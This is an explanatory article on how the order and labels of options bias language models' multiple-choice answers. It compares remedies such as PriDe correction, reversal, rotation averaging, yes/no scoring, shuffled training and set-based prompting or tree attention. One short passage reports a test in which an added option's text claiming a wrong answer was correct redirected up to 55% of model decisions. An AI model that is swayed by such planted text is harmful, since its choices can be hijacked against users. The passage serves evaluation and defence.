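The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore the order. Brucks and Toubia (2025) tried this with a 2023 version of GPT-4 in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They asked which of two words was closer to a third, and ended some prompts with "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." GPT-4 chose the first word 64% to 65% of the time with or without that sentence. The sentence increased Llama 3.1's bias and made it favour the second word.

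Changing the labels reduced one bias but increased another. When Brucks and Toubia replaced the letters with the symbols % and * in comparisons between sets of words, GPT-4's preference for one label fell from 74% to 54%, but the share of times it chose the first set rose from 54% to 73%.

Worked examples in the prompt don't reliably reduce order effects either. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini which of two answers a person would prefer. Swapping the answers lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 0.05 without examples (from 0.56 to 0.51) and by 0.07 with them (from 0.55 to 0.48). For GPT-4o, the examples reduced the drop from 0.03 to 0.02. These models are old, so current ones may respond differently.

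### Correcting for a letter, or reversing the list

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe. It estimates how strongly a model favours each letter by asking about 5% of the questions in several orders, then divides that preference out of every other answer:

corrected P(letter) ∝ P(letter) / estimated preference for that letter

Another method is to ask each question twice, in the given order and in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities, and choose the option with the largest product.

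Suppose a model favours A over B by 1.5 to 1 on the sample. The table shows four invented questions with two options each. Each figure is the odds of the right option over the wrong one, so a figure above 1 means the model answers correctly.

| Question | Right option is A | Right option is B | After dividing out the preference | Product of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 |
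| 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 and 0.6 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.8 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.07 and 0.6 | 0.64 |

The correction divides the right option's odds by 1.5 when that option is A and multiplies them by 1.5 when it is B. This removes the lean on question 1, where the model favours A by exactly 1.5 to 1. On question 2 the lean is 3 to 1, so the correction removes only part of it and the answer still depends on the order. The correction also introduces a lean on question 3, which had none.

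Multiplying the right option's odds in the two orders cancels any lean toward one position, because the lean raises those odds in one order and lowers them by the same factor in the other. The result then depends only on the options' content. On question 4 the model favours the wrong option on content, so it goes from being right in one order to being wrong in both.

With two options, combining the methods adds nothing, because the two factors of 1.5 cancel in the product. Combining them can help with longer lists. Reversing four options moves the first from A to D and the second from B to C, so a preference for A over D cancels. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, but the correction can still remove it.

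Ok and colleagues measured all of this on questions with at least three options. In the next table, the flip rate and the skew (how unevenly the answers that change are spread across the letters) are relative to the uncorrected model. "Accuracy range" is how many points accuracy moves when every correct answer is placed at one letter instead of another. "Rank reversals" is the share of model pairs that swap rank when the options are reordered.

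| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 1.00 | 0.68 | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 0.58 | 0.76 | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The correction changed where the unstable answers fell but hardly changed their number. Reversal removed about a third of the flips. The 0.58 implies a larger reduction because it is a geometric average over models and benchmarks. However, the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by more than accuracy did. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the model chose the option it had already chosen most often across the orders. Some of the added stability therefore comes from repeating wrong answers more consistently.

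### More orders, more calls

Averaging over every possible order would remove order effects, but ten options have 3.6 million orders. A common shortcut is to average over the rotations of the list. In *Consider, Then Choose*, this cut the share of answers that changed after a shuffle from 18.6% to 9.3%, on average across two open models. The rotations keep most neighbouring options together, so the starting order still matters.

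Averaging also can't correct a mistake that a model makes in every order. *Maya a1* reports that a vote over about four orders raised the decision model Laya's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% and took four times as much compute.

Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer from 32 versions of each prompt, which varied the order, the labels, the wording and whether the model had to explain its answer. Each of two randomly drawn sets was then chosen 50% of the time. Random answers would give the same result, so they also compared the answers with a rough independent measure of similarity, and found that the majority answer was more accurate than answers to single prompts.

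A method called Runoff, from *Consider, Then Choose*, reduces the number of options the model has to read when the list is long. It first scores each option alone and keeps a shortlist of at least three that together hold 99% of the probability. It then ranks the shortlist by score, rotates it through every position and averages the results. With 20 options and a shortlist of three, the model reads 20 + 3² = 29 options, compared with 20² = 400 for rotating the full list.

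Neither step of Runoff uses the original order, so its answer can change only if the model answers identical requests differently. With Runoff, GPT-6 Luna's share of changed answers fell from 13.2% to zero, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.0%. Jev still changed 0.9% of its answers. The method is weaker on questions that require reasoning, because the first step more often drops the right answer. Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% on MMLU-Pro with Runoff and 60.1% with full rotation.

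### Asking about one option at a time

With all of these methods, the set of options can still affect the odds of choosing one option over another. To prevent that, Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option and picked the option with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options then changed the log-ratio of two options' "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02, compared with 0.20 to 0.52 when Jev chose from a list.

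However, Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Ties explain little of this gap, since giving Jev full credit for every tie would still have left it about 7 points behind. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69% instead of 85%.

Comparing two plausible options can show which fits better. If a bank's customer writes "My new card still hasn't come", the labels "card has not arrived" and "how long delivery takes" could each get a confident yes when judged alone. Some options, such as "none of the above", make no sense alone. Near-copies dilute the other options, as they did with Kev-4B.

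The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, though. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 9,100 questions to score each option without seeing the others. Their system, Prism-1, was right 79.5% of the time with Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% when the same models read a lettered list after training on the same data. The training rewards the model for scoring the right option above the others, so it teaches the model to give scores that are comparable across options. Jev's yes/no answers may not be comparable in this way, which would explain much of its loss of accuracy.

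Prism-1 depends heavily on this training. Without it, the two models answered only about 30% of the validation questions correctly. On a benchmark that was not in the training data, Prism-1 scored about 4 points lower than the lettered list. Teng and colleagues also tried several ways of letting the options influence one another again, but none improved accuracy by more than chance could explain.

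Separate scoring also gives some protection against manipulation. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text declared a particular wrong answer to be correct. This redirected 3% to 55% of decisions by the other methods they tested, but none of Prism-1's.

### Training on shuffled options

A developer can also train a model on questions whose options appear in random order. *Maya a1* describes an experiment that separates the effect of shuffling from the effect of extra training. Laya's answers changed with the order of the options on 25.8% of the questions before this training, on 11.4% after training with a fixed order, and on 7.2% after training on the same questions with shuffled options. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave averages of 11.3% with a fixed order and 8.5% with shuffling, so the gain from shuffling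 is probably smaller than in the first run.

Training on shuffled options also did not fully remove the model's hidden preference for certain positions. When 12 options had identical descriptions, the trained model still gave the most likely position 2.2 times as much probability as the least likely, down from 4.9 times before training.

More training on shuffled data seems to bring diminishing returns. After Teng and colleagues trained on their shuffled data three times, one new shuffle still changed about 6% of the answers from both models.

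### Hiding the order

Sorting the options alphabetically makes a prompt independent of their original order. This makes the answers repeatable, but some still depend on the arbitrary choice of sorting rule. When Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of one model's answers changed and 8.5% of the other's.

In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) changed the model's internal processing to hide the order of parts of the prompt. A language model gets information about order from each token's position number and from the rule that each token can attend only to the tokens before it. Their method, set-based prompting, changes both.

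Set-based prompting stops the order of the options from affecting the result, provided the options aren't labelled with letters that depend on their order. Suppose a question takes up positions 1 to 20 and the options are "sky blue" and "aqua". Normally "sky blue" starts at position 21 and "aqua" comes after it. In set-based prompting, both start at 21. A rule called an attention mask also stops the tokens of one option from attending to those of the other, while any text after the options can attend to both. Attention adds up weighted contributions from the tokens the mask allows, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping the options leaves the result the same.

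Both changes are necessary. With shared positions alone, a later option could still attend to an earlier one, which would reveal the order. If all the options could attend to one another, the model could not tell which words belonged to which option. In an example from *Set-LLM* (2025), the model could not distinguish "Ann likes tea" and "Bob likes milk" from "Ann likes milk" and "Bob likes tea", because both pairs have the same words at the same positions.

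Set-based prompting guarantees that order won't affect the output, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the model never saw inputs in this form during training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy was usually within the range caused by reordering an ordinary prompt. On the newer models that Teng and colleagues used, set-based prompting without training scored only 48% and 51%. Later designs add training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) trains models on set-based prompts, and *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies shared positions and blocked attention to models that also read images.

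The best comparison of the remedies' accuracy and speed comes from *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, which tests them on one small decision model. Its preferred method, tree attention, gives the options shared positions and stops them from attending to one another, as set-based prompting does. The accuracy figures are averages over seven benchmarks, and the times are medians for questions with 151 options.

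| Method | Average accuracy | Right in every order tested | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 67.9% | 57.5% | 41 ms |
| Prior correction, by position | 67.9% | 55.4% | no extra passes |
| Training on shuffled options, two passes | 68.6% | 58.8% | no extra passes |
| Average of eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% | 268 ms |
| Shortlist, then rotation | 68.5% | 68.5% | 2,768 ms |
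| Options encoded without the question | 60.5% | 60.5% | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 67.9% | 44 ms |

Tree attention removed order effects with almost no loss of accuracy or speed, although training took about 20% longer per step and long documents slowed it down more. Even without retraining, it lost only 1.1 points of average accuracy. The shortlist was slightly more accurate but nearly 70 times slower than an ordinary list. Prior correction made the worst case worse, probably because the small benchmarks gave noisy estimates and the order effects differed from question to question. The model that encoded the options without the question did especially badly on questions containing "not", scoring 44% against the ordinary model's 68%.

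Even when the order of the options is hidden from the model, adding an option can change the odds between the others. In tree attention, this can happen because the token from which the program reads the answer attends to every option. Teng and colleagues measured the effect in their own version of Set-LLM, where adding an irrelevant option moved 3 to 4 percentage points of probability among the original options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that deliberately compares the options in a final step that ignores their order. A design that compares options can therefore avoid order effects, but it can't guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

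Only someone who controls the model can make these changes. Guan and colleagues point out that set-based prompting isn't feasible for closed models, whose users can only change the prompt or call the model more often.

### A test for two options

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its assistant prefers headphones A or B. It could test four option sets in each of five realistic tasks, such as answering a customer's question, filling a basket or writing a buying guide. The buyer's needs should be the same in every task, because different needs are a good reason to choose differently. Listing the products without letters and asking the assistant to name its choice avoids label bias.

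| Option set | Orders | Runs per order | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| A, B and an unrelated product | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| A, B and a near-copy of B | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| A, B and a decoy worse than B | 6 | 20 | 120 |

This makes 480 calls per task and 2,400 in total. They would cost about five cents at the price Rajput and colleagues paid for Jev, though a chatbot that reasons first would cost far more. If the shop can read the probabilities directly, it needs only one call for each of the 20 lists in each task, or 100 calls in total, plus some repeats to measure noise. If the assistant's answer to each list stays the same over the first few runs, further runs add little, and it would be better to use the calls to test more wordings or tasks.

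For each order within each task, the shop counts the choices of A and B and calculates

L = ln( (choices of A + 0.5) / (choices of B + 0.5) )

Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero when one product is never chosen. The shop then averages L over the orders and compares the option sets within each task. Pooling raw counts from different tasks could make IIA appear violated when it isn't, as happened with the language-model judges.

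If A and B are nearly tied and few choices go to the third product, the average L for one set in one task has a standard error of about 0.18. A shift between two sets has to exceed about 0.5 in a single task, or 0.23 when averaged over all five, to be distinguishable from noise. For the near-copy of B, the shop should use the family log-odds, which compare A with B and the copy combined.

The more options a question has, the more orderings it takes to find unstable answers. *Maya a1* reports that two random orders exposed 77% of Laya's unstable answers on questions with three options, but only 48% on questions with twelve.

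The shop should report the result for each order and task as well as the average. These two invented assistants have the same average:

| | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when B is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Assistant 2 | 95% | 25% | 60% |

If the shop's software always lists B first, Assistant 2 will recommend B to three customers out of four, even though it chose A more often in the test. The test average predicts what customers get only if the software also varies the order or combines several calls. Averaging across tasks can also hide instability, if an assistant prefers A when answering questions and B when filling baskets. The shop could ask in both orders each time and have a person decide when the answers differ, but that would double the number of calls.

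The risk is greater for an agent that makes a series of choices and queries the model only once for each. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* tested Mammoth 27B, one of the steadiest models in the study, on tasks that involve using websites. After one step, the share of tasks it got right in every order tested was 89% of its average success rate. By the fifth step, that figure was 54%.
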